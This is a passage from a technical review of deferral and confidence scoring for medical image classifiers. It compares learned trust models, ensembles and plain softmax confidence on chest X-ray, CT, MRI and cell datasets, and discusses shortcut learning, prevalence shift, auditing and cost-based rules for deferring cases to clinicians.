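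ConfidNet, the closest of the nine to a trust model, did not consistently beat plain confidence either, but its test was narrower. Bernhardt and colleagues used it with only one network design per dataset because of the computing it requires, and they skipped its second training stage, in which it learns its own features. They also show the individual results as box plots without a table of values, so ConfidNet may still have a small advantage on chest X-rays.

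The chest X-ray test set, with over 5,000 images, gives much stronger evidence than the breast ultrasound test set. The ultrasound set has about 156 images and about 40 errors, so even a useful score might not show a clear advantage on it.

Bernhardt and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scores they tested, and later work has not overturned it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still treats plain confidence as the baseline that other scores must improve on, and cites a medical benchmark in which no score was best in every setting.

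### ConfidNet on six more collections

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. They used six image collections, of which only CAMELYON, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, was medical. They similarly found that no published method beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions.

In their main comparison, the base classifier sometimes differs between scores, because they decided separately for each score whether to train it with dropout. The table below compares ConfidNet with plain confidence from a classifier of the same accuracy, using results from elsewhere in their paper where necessary. The last two columns give the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all coverage levels, on test images from the same source as the training images.

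| Collection | Classifier accuracy | Plain confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON (lymph-node tissue) | 94.0% | 1.01% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 73.3% | 7.74% | 7.27% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 94.3% | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 0.49% | 0.48% |
| BREEDS (photographs) | 92.7% | 0.82% | 0.83% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 76.0% | 6.90% | 14.3% |

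Compared with plain confidence, ConfidNet halved the average error rate on the tissue images and raised the area under the curve for finding errors from 0.89 to 0.96. Accuracy was the same, so this looks like a real improvement in ranking. But on the wildlife images, ConfidNet doubled the average error rate. The differences on the other four collections were small.

In the CIFAR-100 row, the result depends on the choice of baseline. ConfidNet does better than plain confidence when the classifiers are equally accurate. In the main comparison, plain confidence does better, with an average error rate of 7.02%, because Jaeger and colleagues took it from a classifier trained without dropout, which was 75.1% accurate. Someone building a system from scratch would do better with that classifier and no trust model.

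A better base classifier made an even larger difference on the tissue images. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose to 99.6% and the average error rate with plain confidence fell to 0.009%, compared with the 0.50% that ConfidNet achieved with the smaller network. Jaeger and colleagues did not test ConfidNet on the transformer, so it could have improved the ranking there too, but the transformer made few errors to find.

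Extra inputs can also make learned trust worse at finding errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports an experiment on photographs of animals and vehicles in which a combination of confidence, entropy and a distance between feature vectors found errors less well than confidence alone. The classifier was wrong on only 76 of the 1,000 images in the fitting set, which may be too few errors to learn how much weight to give the distance.

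### DEGRE and its small test sets

DEGRE, the gating network that judges an ensemble from its largest averaged probability and entropy, has the strongest published results. Nguyen Hong and colleagues tested it on twelve collections of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. On average, its risk-coverage area was 68.2% smaller than that of the standard ensemble, which used its largest averaged probability after temperature scaling as its confidence score.

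The set-up has real strengths. Both scores judge an ensemble's diagnoses, and the gating network learned from cases outside the training and test sets. The areas also compare the scores at every review rate, although the published thresholds defer different numbers of cases. The published percentages allow the actual counts to be worked out:

| Test set | Score | Cases deferred | Errors accepted | Risk-coverage area |
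|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 COVID-19 X-rays, three networks | Plain | 40 | 4 | 0.0028 |
| | DEGRE | 34 | 3 | 0.0018 |
| 420 COVID-19 X-rays, five networks | Plain | 40 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| | DEGRE | 18 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 30 head CT scans, five networks | Plain | 5 | 2 | 0.0334 |
| | DEGRE | 2 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| 324 brain haemorrhage CT images, five networks | Plain | 15 | 16 | 0.0221 |
| | DEGRE | 24 | about 14 | 0.0043 |

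On the X-rays, DEGRE with three networks results in one fewer error and six fewer reviews than the plain score. With five networks, it defers less than half as many cases, but the areas under the two methods' curves are nearly equal, so most of that reduction probably comes from the difference in thresholds. The plain score might have avoided a similar number of reviews with a looser threshold.

The large gains are on the haemorrhage scans, and they are hard to explain. Detecting a haemorrhage is a two-class task, so the gating network's two inputs carry the same information. The test set has 30 scans, and a validation set of similar size would contain only a few errors to learn a better ranking from.

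One of the areas, 0.0043, also looks too small. The published counts imply that the five-network ensemble made 24 errors on the 324 haemorrhage images, and that DEGRE accepted about 14 of those errors. Even if those 14 ranked last among the accepted images and the remaining errors ranked last overall, the area would be about 0.005. Averaging over three runs or an unusual way of computing the area might explain the difference.

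In the reported results, DEGRE beats a reasonable plain confidence score at equal review rates. But each test set contains few errors and the improvement has no obvious source, so the result needs to be repeated on larger datasets before a hospital relies on it.

### Entropy thresholds on chest X-rays

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, worked with 122,830 chest X-rays and four conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, in which material fills the air spaces. They compared deferring predictions with high entropy to deferring those whose confidence interval includes a probability of 0.5.

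Neither rule uses a trust model, so the study can't show whether learned trust beats plain confidence, but it does give an idea of what plain rules achieve. Aperstein and colleagues report an average area under the curve for recognising the four conditions of 0.79 without deferral, 0.81 with the interval rule and 0.83 with the entropy rule. However, the simple averages of their published figures for each condition are 0.79, 0.79 and 0.80, so the benefit may be much smaller than reported.

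The review rates also varied widely. The entropy rule deferred 0.88% of cases for one condition in one hospital collection and 45.73% for another condition in a different collection. Some entropy thresholds reached 0.69, just below the maximum of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). At those thresholds, the rule deferred only predictions with a probability between about 0.46 and 0.54.

Deferring more cases did not always help. For consolidation in the US National Institutes of Health dataset, the rule deferred 43% of cases, yet the area under the curve for recognising the condition fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The accepted cases evidently still contained many confident errors. A trust model might have caught some of them and would have been easy to test at the same review rates.

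### Pap smears and the value of a second network

A change to the base classifier can improve the ranking without any trust model. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, classified 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal. They compared one network with an ensemble that averaged its probabilities with those of a second network. They used the largest probability as the deferral score for both, and tested on five separate parts of the data in turn.

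| | Single network | Two-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 917 cells | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Average risk-coverage area | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |

The ensemble halved the risk-coverage area and lowered it in all five parts. Fewer errors can explain only some of this drop. If the ranking had stayed equally good, the area would have fallen roughly in line with the number of errors, from 0.0045 to about 0.0036. Most of the improvement seems to come from better ranking. Averaging lowers the confidence of an error when only one network makes it confidently, while cases that both networks get right stay near the top of the ranking.

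The rise in coverage before the first error is more striking but less reliable, because one misclassified cell determines each figure. The single network's first error was at about the 168th cell in its ranking, and without that cell its coverage might have been very different.

The ensemble also missed four more abnormal cells, the more dangerous error in cancer screening. The area under the risk-coverage curve counts every error equally, so it does not reflect this greater danger. Albzour and Lam suggest weighting errors in the curve by clinical harm, but they did not compute this version.

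Both scores in this study are plain confidence, so the study is not evidence for learned trust. If anything, it raises the standard a trust model has to meet, because averaging two networks is simple and a trust model that beats the confidence of one network may not beat the averaged confidence of two.

### A monitor for a closed commercial model

Hospitals often buy systems that give only a yes or no, without a probability to threshold. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for one such product, which detects bleeding in head CT scans. They trained five networks separately for the same task on up to 18,370 public scans, and the monitor's score is the number of networks that agree with the commercial model.

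They tested it on 2,919 CT studies from Stanford:

| | All five networks agree | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial model right** | 1,479 | 848 |
| **Commercial model wrong** | 138 | 454 |

If radiologists reviewed every study with any disagreement, they would review 45% of the studies, which contain 454 of the 592 errors (77%). A random sample of the same size would contain about 264. The error rate among the unreviewed studies would be 8.5%, compared with 20.3% for the commercial model alone.

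Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes the monitor as failing in only 4% of cases. That figure is the 138 undetected errors divided by all studies, including those that the commercial model got right. The monitor missed 23% of the model's errors. Most of the undetected errors were also serious. The counts match the number of patients with bleeding only if 117 of the 138 are haemorrhages that all six networks missed. Many were very faint, so separately trained networks can miss the same haemorrhages.

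The monitor's value depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that flags a "no haemorrhage" result only if all five networks disagree with it. They estimated that if 5% of patients had bleeding, reviewing these flags would improve accuracy by 0.41% and cause unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases. They consider this a poor trade-off because the rate of unnecessary reviews is higher than the gain in accuracy. But many hospitals would probably accept it, since it amounts to about three or four unnecessary reviews for each missed haemorrhage found, assuming that the radiologist always reads the scan correctly.

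The commercial product had no plain confidence score to compare with the monitor. But the monitor's own networks produce probabilities, and Fang and colleagues could have tested a simpler system that used the average of those probabilities both to diagnose and to defer. They also monitored an open-source model but did not compare the monitor with that model's own confidence. The results show that independent networks can find many of a closed system's errors, but they do not show that agreement between those networks is better than a plain confidence score when one is available.

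### Two readings of the results

The more hopeful reading is that learned trust works when it adds useful information. Rabanser reports that corrections using the classifier's features can achieve the reordering that Rabanser and Papernot call for. ConfidNet's result on lymph-node tissue fits this reading, as does the Stanford monitor, whose networks analyze the scan directly and may detect something that the commercial model missed. The failures in the benchmarks could then be due to weak inputs or too few errors to learn from.

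A sceptic could argue that most of the gains come from weak baselines or favourable datasets. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' tests, rounding alone lowered the performance of plain confidence by nine points, more than ConfidNet gained on the tissue images. DEGRE's largest improvements come from test sets with few errors, and ConfidNet succeeded on one collection but failed on another. Researchers who try many scores on many datasets will find some that beat plain confidence by chance.

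The evidence so far favours the view that scores computed from a single base classifier's outputs and features don't find errors reliably better than plain confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues tested such scores under well-controlled conditions and found no reliable gain. The question is more open for independent networks, because nobody in these studies compared a monitor like Stanford's with a strong plain score at the same review rate.

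*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a design that could separate the two readings. It fits two formulas for finding errors. The first uses the classifier's confidence and how much its output changes when the image is slightly altered. The second also uses a signal taken from a map of the image regions that influenced the classifier. The difference in how well the formulas find errors therefore shows what that signal adds. Researchers could test a trust model's score in the same way.

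If the hopeful reading is right, the gain will persist when the baseline is a well-built ensemble and will appear on most large medical datasets. The sceptical reading is right if the gain shrinks towards zero as the baseline improves, or appears on only a few datasets.

The COVID-19 collection is large enough to show clearly whether learned trust finds errors better than plain confidence. At τ = 0.1, the trust model accepted 46 errors per 10,000 X-rays. If a plain threshold with the same review rate accepted about 100, the difference in a typical test set of 25,000 images would be well over 100 errors, too many to be due to chance. The second network would have added almost nothing if the plain threshold accepted only about 50 per 10,000.

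## What happens when the hospital or the patients change

A trust model could fail at another hospital even if it clearly beat plain confidence on the COVID-19 collection. It learns which predictions to accept from how the base classifier performed on one set of images, and the classifier may perform differently on images from other machines or other patients. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

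In the earlier example, the base classifier made most of its errors on bedside X-rays from portable machines, so a trust model could learn to defer them. A second hospital might have a good portable machine and an old fixed one that produces faint images. There, the trust model would still defer the bedside images even though the base classifier classifies them accurately, and it could accept wrong diagnoses on the faint ones.

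The classifier's own confidence score can also fail when the hospital or the patients change. A trust model adds a second set of learned patterns that can go out of date, and it may not be much of an independent check. If an unfamiliar image produces a feature vector typical of COVID-19, the base classifier will confidently diagnose COVID-19, and a trust model using the same vector will probably accept the diagnosis.

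### Networks that recognise where an X-ray came from

This kind of failure is well documented in COVID-19 imaging. Few hospitals had published large collections with both infected and uninfected patients, so many researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as contrast or the lettering on the film, then predicts the diagnosis. A network can score well by learning that difference, which researchers call a shortcut.

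In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The second, meant to be a fairer test, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

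DeGrave and colleagues found that the area under the curve for recognising COVID-19 was above 0.99 on new images from the dataset used in training. On the other dataset, it fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset the networks were trained on. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second. Taking both classes from one region did not prevent the drop.

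The researchers also tested whether the outside cases were simply harder, since many positive images in the first dataset came from publications, which tend to show obvious disease. But the gap remained when they counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models did no better, including a linear classifier that used 1,024 fixed features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Leaving the feature extractor unchanged therefore doesn't protect against shortcuts, and the COVID-19 experiment by Gharoun and colleagues has a similar design.

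To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the side markers and image borders too.

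They then swapped the side markers, which are letters outside the lungs, between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. In the positive image, it fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, which would still pass an entropy threshold of 0.1. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

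Most developers at the time would not have noticed such a problem. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. Of the 61 studies that passed their quality screening, 47 tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Another 13 reported tests on outside data, but one of these used a collection that contained its training images.

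Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. They rated 54 of the 61 studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect. In some studies, the uninfected comparison group consisted of children, so a network could have done well by telling children from adults. The review covers only the first months of the pandemic and does not directly assess later systems, but the later COVID-19 collection includes images from the same period.

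### How a trust model can reinforce a shortcut

A trust model's labels depend on whether the diagnosis was right, regardless of how the base classifier reached it. Suppose 1,000 training X-rays carry a certain side marker and 990 of them come from infected patients. The base classifier learns to diagnose "COVID-19" with a confidence of 0.99 whenever it detects the marker. Since 990 of those diagnoses are right, the trust model learns to accept them.

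Suppose a new hospital puts the same marker on every X-ray, and 50 of its next 1,000 patients have COVID-19. The base classifier diagnoses COVID-19 in all 1,000, the trust model accepts every diagnosis, and 950 of the diagnoses are wrong.

Out-of-fold prediction would not prevent this, because the held-out images come from the same sources and the shortcut works just as well on them. An ensemble would not help much either if all its networks learned the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues did not test a trust model, so how often this happens is unknown.

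### Where the images in the COVID-19 collection came from

Wu and colleagues built their collection, COVIDx CXR-4, by adding Spanish images to an older one. The additions came from BIMCV, a medical image bank in the Valencia region, which supplied both positive and negative cases. Pavlova, Tuinstra and colleagues (2022), in *COVIDx CXR-3*, had assembled the older collection from eight sources. Subtracting its counts from those of the new one gives a rough idea of what Wu and colleagues added, assuming that they kept all the older images:

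| | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Older collection (CXR-3) | 16,194 | 14,192 |
| Added from BIMCV (estimated) | 49,487 | 4,945 |
| **New collection (CXR-4)** | **65,681** | **19,137** |

About 91% of the added images are positive, and about 74% of all the negatives come from the older collection. An image's label can therefore often be guessed from its source. The confounding is less extreme than in DeGrave and colleagues' datasets because BIMCV also supplied some negatives.

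In an earlier version of the collection, every negative image came from a pneumonia-detection contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) used that version to test for shortcuts in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. If the 14,192 older negatives in CXR-4 also come from the contest, a program could reach 94% accuracy without detecting the disease. It would label contest images "no COVID-19" and everything else "COVID-19", which would be correct for all the infected images and 74% of the negatives.

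That is slightly better than the 90% to 92% that Gharoun and colleagues' base classifiers achieved. Their vision transformer with dropout had a similar pattern of errors, recognising 97% or 98% of infected images but only about 71% of the others. The similarity could be a coincidence, since a network that used only the lungs might produce the same figures. Wu and colleagues do not report a test for shortcuts, so confounding in CXR-4 is a risk but has not been established.

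Direct evidence exists for its predecessors. Dhont and colleagues trained four standard networks on several combinations of BIMCV images and the earlier COVIDx version. One combination, which took its positive images from BIMCV and its negative images from COVIDx, resembles the main sources of CXR-4. On new images from the same sources, the networks found at least 98% of the COVID-19 cases, and at least 94% of their positive diagnoses were correct.

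The researchers then reversed the sources, testing the same networks on positives from COVIDx and negatives from BIMCV. The networks found 42% to 80% of the infected cases, but the published rates imply that they also diagnosed COVID-19 in roughly 280 to 300 of the 300 uninfected BIMCV patients. Networks trained on the opposite combination recognised only 4% to 8% of infected cases after the swap. A network that had learned the signs of COVID-19 should not fail this badly when only the source of the images changes.

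Networks trained on BIMCV alone had much less impressive results, but they were more consistent across datasets. They found 59% to 71% of infected cases in BIMCV and 57% to 72% in COVIDx. These rates may be closer to what such networks can really detect in an X-ray.

Dhont and colleagues found that masking the image to remove side markers was not enough. They set every pixel outside the lungs to zero before training and testing, and the networks trained on COVIDx still did about as well on COVIDx and much worse on BIMCV. The sources evidently differed in contrast, noise or other properties of the whole image, even though all the images had gone through the same resizing and contrast correction.

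Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, did the reverse and removed the lungs. One network sorted intact X-rays from another early version of COVIDx into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19 with 91.0% accuracy. After training on images without lungs, it was still 90.3% accurate. The outline of the lungs remained visible and could carry some information about disease, so the researchers also covered the whole area with rectangles, and accuracy fell only to 84.7%.

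The official CXR-4 test set would not expose this kind of shortcut because Wu and colleagues drew it from largely the same sources as the training set, although the two sets share no patients. Testing on the BIMCV images alone would be more informative, because they all come from one source, so the source could not indicate the diagnosis. Researchers could test both the base classifier and the trust model this way without collecting new X-rays.

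### When the disease becomes rarer

Even if a network relies only on genuine signs of disease, its positive diagnoses become less reliable when fewer patients are infected. Outside a severe outbreak, few hospitals would see an infection rate close to the 77% in the COVID-19 collection.

Suppose the system accepts a correct "COVID-19" diagnosis for 50% of infected patients and a wrong one for 1% of uninfected patients. If an accepted "COVID-19" diagnosis counts as a positive test, its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 99%. With a share $\pi$ of patients infected, the share of accepted positive diagnoses that are wrong is

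$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}{(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity}) + \pi \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Patients infected | Accepted "COVID-19", right | Accepted "COVID-19", wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3,850 | 23 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 27.5% |

The network and the trust model are the same in every row. At 5% prevalence, more than a quarter of the positive diagnoses that no clinician reviews are wrong. Without deferral, a base classifier that recognises 97.5% of infected and 71% of uninfected patients would do worse, with 85% of its positive diagnoses wrong at 5% prevalence and 8% wrong at the higher prevalence.

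The false trust rate greatly understates this change. If the system also accepts a wrong "no COVID-19" diagnosis for 0.3% of infected patients, it accepts 46 errors in total at 77% prevalence (the same number as in the COVID-19 experiment) and about 97 at 5% prevalence. The false trust rate roughly doubles, from 0.46% to 0.97%, while the share of wrong diagnoses among accepted positives rises 46-fold.

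A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct the base classifier's probabilities. It converts each probability of COVID-19 into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and multiplies them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.77/0.23} \approx \frac{\text{old odds}}{64}$$

A COVID-19 probability of 0.97 then becomes 0.34, so the diagnosis changes to "no COVID-19". A prediction would have to start at about 0.9995 to end at 0.97 after the correction. "No COVID-19" diagnoses become more reliable. The correction can therefore change the order in which cases are deferred, which temperature scaling cannot do with two classes. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis has much the same effect.

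The correction assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated and that infected patients look the same at both hospitals, as do uninfected patients. The second assumption often fails. A hospital with few COVID-19 cases may have many patients with other kinds of pneumonia, whose X-rays are harder to tell apart from COVID-19 than those of healthy people. The trust model would need its own correction, because its labels reflect how often each kind of diagnosis was right at the old prevalence.

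### Stated confidence on brain MRI

The same problem takes another form in vision-language models, newer systems that answer written questions about images and can give a confidence figure with each answer. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight such models whether slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or gross abnormality. They tested whether setting a threshold on the stated confidence would make deferral safe.

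Patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, supplied 1,206 slices, and healthy volunteers supplied 2,682. Of the patients' slices, 70% showed a tumour or treatment-related change. For the glioma patients, no threshold for any model kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could accept 24.4% of slices, and no other model could accept more than 2.5%.

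Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Across both groups, its confidence in "yes" answers, which reported an abnormality, averaged 0.969 when they were right and 0.970 when they were wrong. For "no" answers, the average was 0.905 either way. A threshold between these values mainly accepts "yes" answers and defers "no" answers, so the result depends on how often "yes" is right in a given group of patients.

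Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated how the share of wrong "yes" answers would change with the share of abnormal slices, keeping each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed. At the original 70% abnormal, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal, 81% would be wrong. The calculation is the same as in the COVID-19 example but uses measured error rates. It covers all "yes" answers, so it does not show how a particular confidence threshold would perform after the change.

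Testing on the wrong population could also make a bad model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on about 4% of the healthy volunteers' slices, so it would have met the 5% limit without deferring any. But on the glioma patients, it found only 42% of the abnormal slices.

These results come from general-purpose models and one medical variant, none trained for this decision, so they may be weak evidence about a well-trained image classifier's probabilities. The reference answers are also imperfect, because the researchers derived them from outlines of the tumour and treated area, and some outlined areas may not be visible on the individual slice. Even when the test was restricted to large abnormalities and clearly separate normal slices, no model could meet the 5% limit.

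### Testing at outside hospitals

The most direct check is to run the whole system on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared ten published chest X-ray models on twelve datasets from six countries, seven of them public benchmarks and five of them hospital collections. Most models had lower specificity on the hospital collections than on the benchmarks, meaning they correctly cleared a smaller share of patients without disease. The drop was 15, 13 and 9 percentage points for three of the models. With thresholds set to miss few abnormalities, the best models cleared only about a third of the truly negative examinations.

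A test of a deferral system at a new hospital or on a new patient group should report, for each diagnosis, the share of cases sent to clinicians and the errors among the cases accepted without review. Accuracy on all cases is not enough, because the trust model could fail even where the base classifier does well.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, sicker patients are more often X-rayed from front to back with a portable machine, and networks easily recognise this view at a new hospital. If infected patients there are also more likely to be very ill, a network that recognises the view will seem to recognise COVID-19. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and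 negative cases, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders.

### Refitting the threshold locally

A hospital can also use a sample of local patients with known diagnoses to choose its own threshold. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recommend doing this for every population a system will serve, then checking the error rate on a separate set of patients.

However, changing the threshold doesn't change how the cases are ranked. In the side-marker example, all 1,000 patients at the new hospital get nearly the same high score, so no threshold can separate the 50 correct diagnoses from the 950 incorrect ones. The hospital would have to retrain the models or stop using them.

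Local samples also need to be large. At 5% prevalence, a sample of 1,000 patients would contain about 25 correct accepted "COVID-19" diagnoses and nine or ten wrong ones. An error rate estimated from some 35 cases could be off by 15 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 accepted diagnoses with no errors.

### Auditing accepted cases

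Once the system is in use, clinicians see the cases it defers but not the ones it accepts. Its confident errors are all among the accepted cases, so the hospital may not learn of them until a patient returns. Auditing a random sample of accepted cases is the simplest way to find these errors earlier.

Suppose a hospital expects 1% of accepted diagnoses to be wrong. It audits 250 accepted diagnoses and investigates if it finds six or more errors. If the error rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If the rate has risen to 5%, the audit has about a 99% chance of detecting it. At a coverage of 48%, a hospital that audits one accepted case in 20 would need roughly 10,000 X-rays to complete the sample, so a small hospital would need to audit a larger share.

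A simple random sample works less well when the errors are concentrated in one diagnosis. In the example with 5% prevalence, 27.5% of accepted "COVID-19" diagnoses are wrong, but these diagnoses are a small part of all accepted cases. If coverage is still 48%, an audit of 250 accepted cases would find about five errors on average and, more often than not, fewer than the limit of six. Auditing 50 of the accepted "COVID-19" diagnoses would find about 14 errors, compared with fewer than one at the original prevalence. The hospital should therefore sample each diagnosis separately.

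The auditor should read the X-ray without seeing the network's diagnosis. A laboratory test is better, because a radiologist may miss the same faint infection as the network. The audited cases are also useful for retraining the trust model. The hospital already has a clinician's diagnosis for each deferred case, but retraining only on those cases would give the model no new examples of the confident errors it had failed to catch.

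## Deferral rules that compare the model with the clinician

A trust flag depends only on how likely the base classifier is to be right, but the benefit to the patient of deferring also depends on how likely the clinician is to be right about the same image. In the 10,000-image example from the COVID-19 experiment, the base classifier was right on about 85% of the 5,166 deferred X-rays. A radiologist who was right on 90% of those images would remove about 280 errors, while one who was right on 80% would add about 235.

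### The cost rule

A hospital should defer a case only if the expected cost of the model's errors is greater than the expected cost of the clinician's errors plus the cost of the review:

$$C_{\text{model}}(x) > C_{\text{clinician}}(x) + \kappa$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\kappa$ is the cost of a review. Each expected error cost combines missed infections and false alarms:

$$C(x) = c_{\text{miss}}\,P(\text{missed infection} \mid x) + c_{\text{false}}\,P(\text{false alarm} \mid x)$$

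Suppose again that a missed infection is as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews and a false alarm is as bad as 10. The base classifier labels two hypothetical X-rays "no COVID-19", each with a calibrated confidence of 0.9. The first comes from a portable machine whose images are hard for the network to classify but not for a radiologist. The second has a few vague marks that a radiologist cannot interpret any better than the network can.

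| | Bedside X-ray | X-ray with vague marks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model misses an infection | 10% | 10% |
| **Cost of accepting** | **5.0** | **5.0** |
| Chance that the clinician misses an infection | 2% | 9% |
| Chance that the clinician raises a false alarm | 3% | 8% |
| Cost of the clinician's errors | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Cost of the review | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Cost of deferring** | **2.3** | **6.3** |

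Deferring the first X-ray saves the equivalent of 2.7 reviews. Deferring the second does harm, even before counting the review itself, because the clinician's false alarms outweigh the few extra infections found. A perfect trust model would give both X-rays the same score, since both diagnoses have a 90% chance of being right.

The 2% limit used earlier for "no COVID-19" diagnoses would defer both. That limit was set assuming the clinician is always right, in which case the cost rule reduces to Chow's rule.

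*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system that sends eye images to one of several glaucoma readers, with separate penalties for missed disease, false alarms and readers' time. The diagnostic model is fixed, and training changes only the rule that chooses who decides. The training loss penalizes clinicians for actual mistakes, but it penalizes the model for the probability it gave to the wrong class, even when its diagnosis was right. A calibrated prediction at 0.95 is wrong 5% of the time, but if missed disease and false alarms are equally harmful, its average penalty is 9.5% of the penalty for an error. The rule will therefore tend to defer too often. Only one of the three image collections includes ophthalmologists' own diagnoses.

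### When plain confidence is enough

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies a small classifier that can pass images to a larger one. The same mathematics applies when the second decider is a clinician. If all errors are equally harmful, the best rule defers when the second decider's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for deferring.

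Deferring based on the model's confidence alone works just as well if it ranks cases for deferral in the same order as the difference between the clinician's and the model's chances of being right. This happens, for example, when the clinician is equally likely to be right on every image. A hospital whose radiologists miss 5% of infections on both clear and unclear X-rays would gain nothing from modelling their errors.

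Jitkrittum and colleagues found three situations in which a learned rule did better:

- **The second model was a specialist.** They trained it on every dog photograph in the ImageNet collection but only a few per cent of the other photographs. Plain confidence sent it difficult photographs of all kinds, while the learned rule sent mostly dogs.
- **Some labels were random.** Neither model could learn those classes, so deferring them was a waste. Plain confidence deferred them anyway.
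- **The mix of classes changed between training and testing.** The larger model coped better with classes that had been rare in training, and the learned rule found those images.

Without these complications, the model's confidence alone worked about as well as the learned rules. All three complications have medical counterparts, such as a chest specialist reading bone injuries, or infections that do not show on an X-ray.

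To train one of these rules, Jitkrittum and colleagues label each past case by what deferral would have gained. With a clinician as the second decider, the labels would be:

| Model | Clinician | Trust label (correctness alone) | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A network that predicts the last column estimates the difference used in the best rule. If a hospital's clinicians can review only 100 cases a day, they should review those with the largest predicted gain, which may not be the ones the model is least sure about.

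The learned rule can also fail. In a version of the dog experiment where the second model had seen 8% of the other photographs, its strengths were harder to predict, and a small network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units badly overfitted. Clinicians' errors may be even harder to predict, since some come from tiredness or interruptions that the image doesn't show. If nothing in the image predicts the errors, the best estimate of the clinician's accuracy is a constant, and the rule depends only on the model's confidence.

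### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

Learning to defer means training a rule that sends each case to either the model or the human, depending on which is expected to do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this by adding a "defer" output to the classifier alongside the diagnoses. Softmax then converts all the outputs into shares that add up to one. The system defers when the "defer" share is at least as large as the share of every diagnosis.

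Each training image needs a true diagnosis $y$ and a clinician's diagnosis $m$. The joint loss is

$$L = -\log q_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary training penalty for a classifier. The second rewards deferral, but only on images that the clinician diagnosed correctly.

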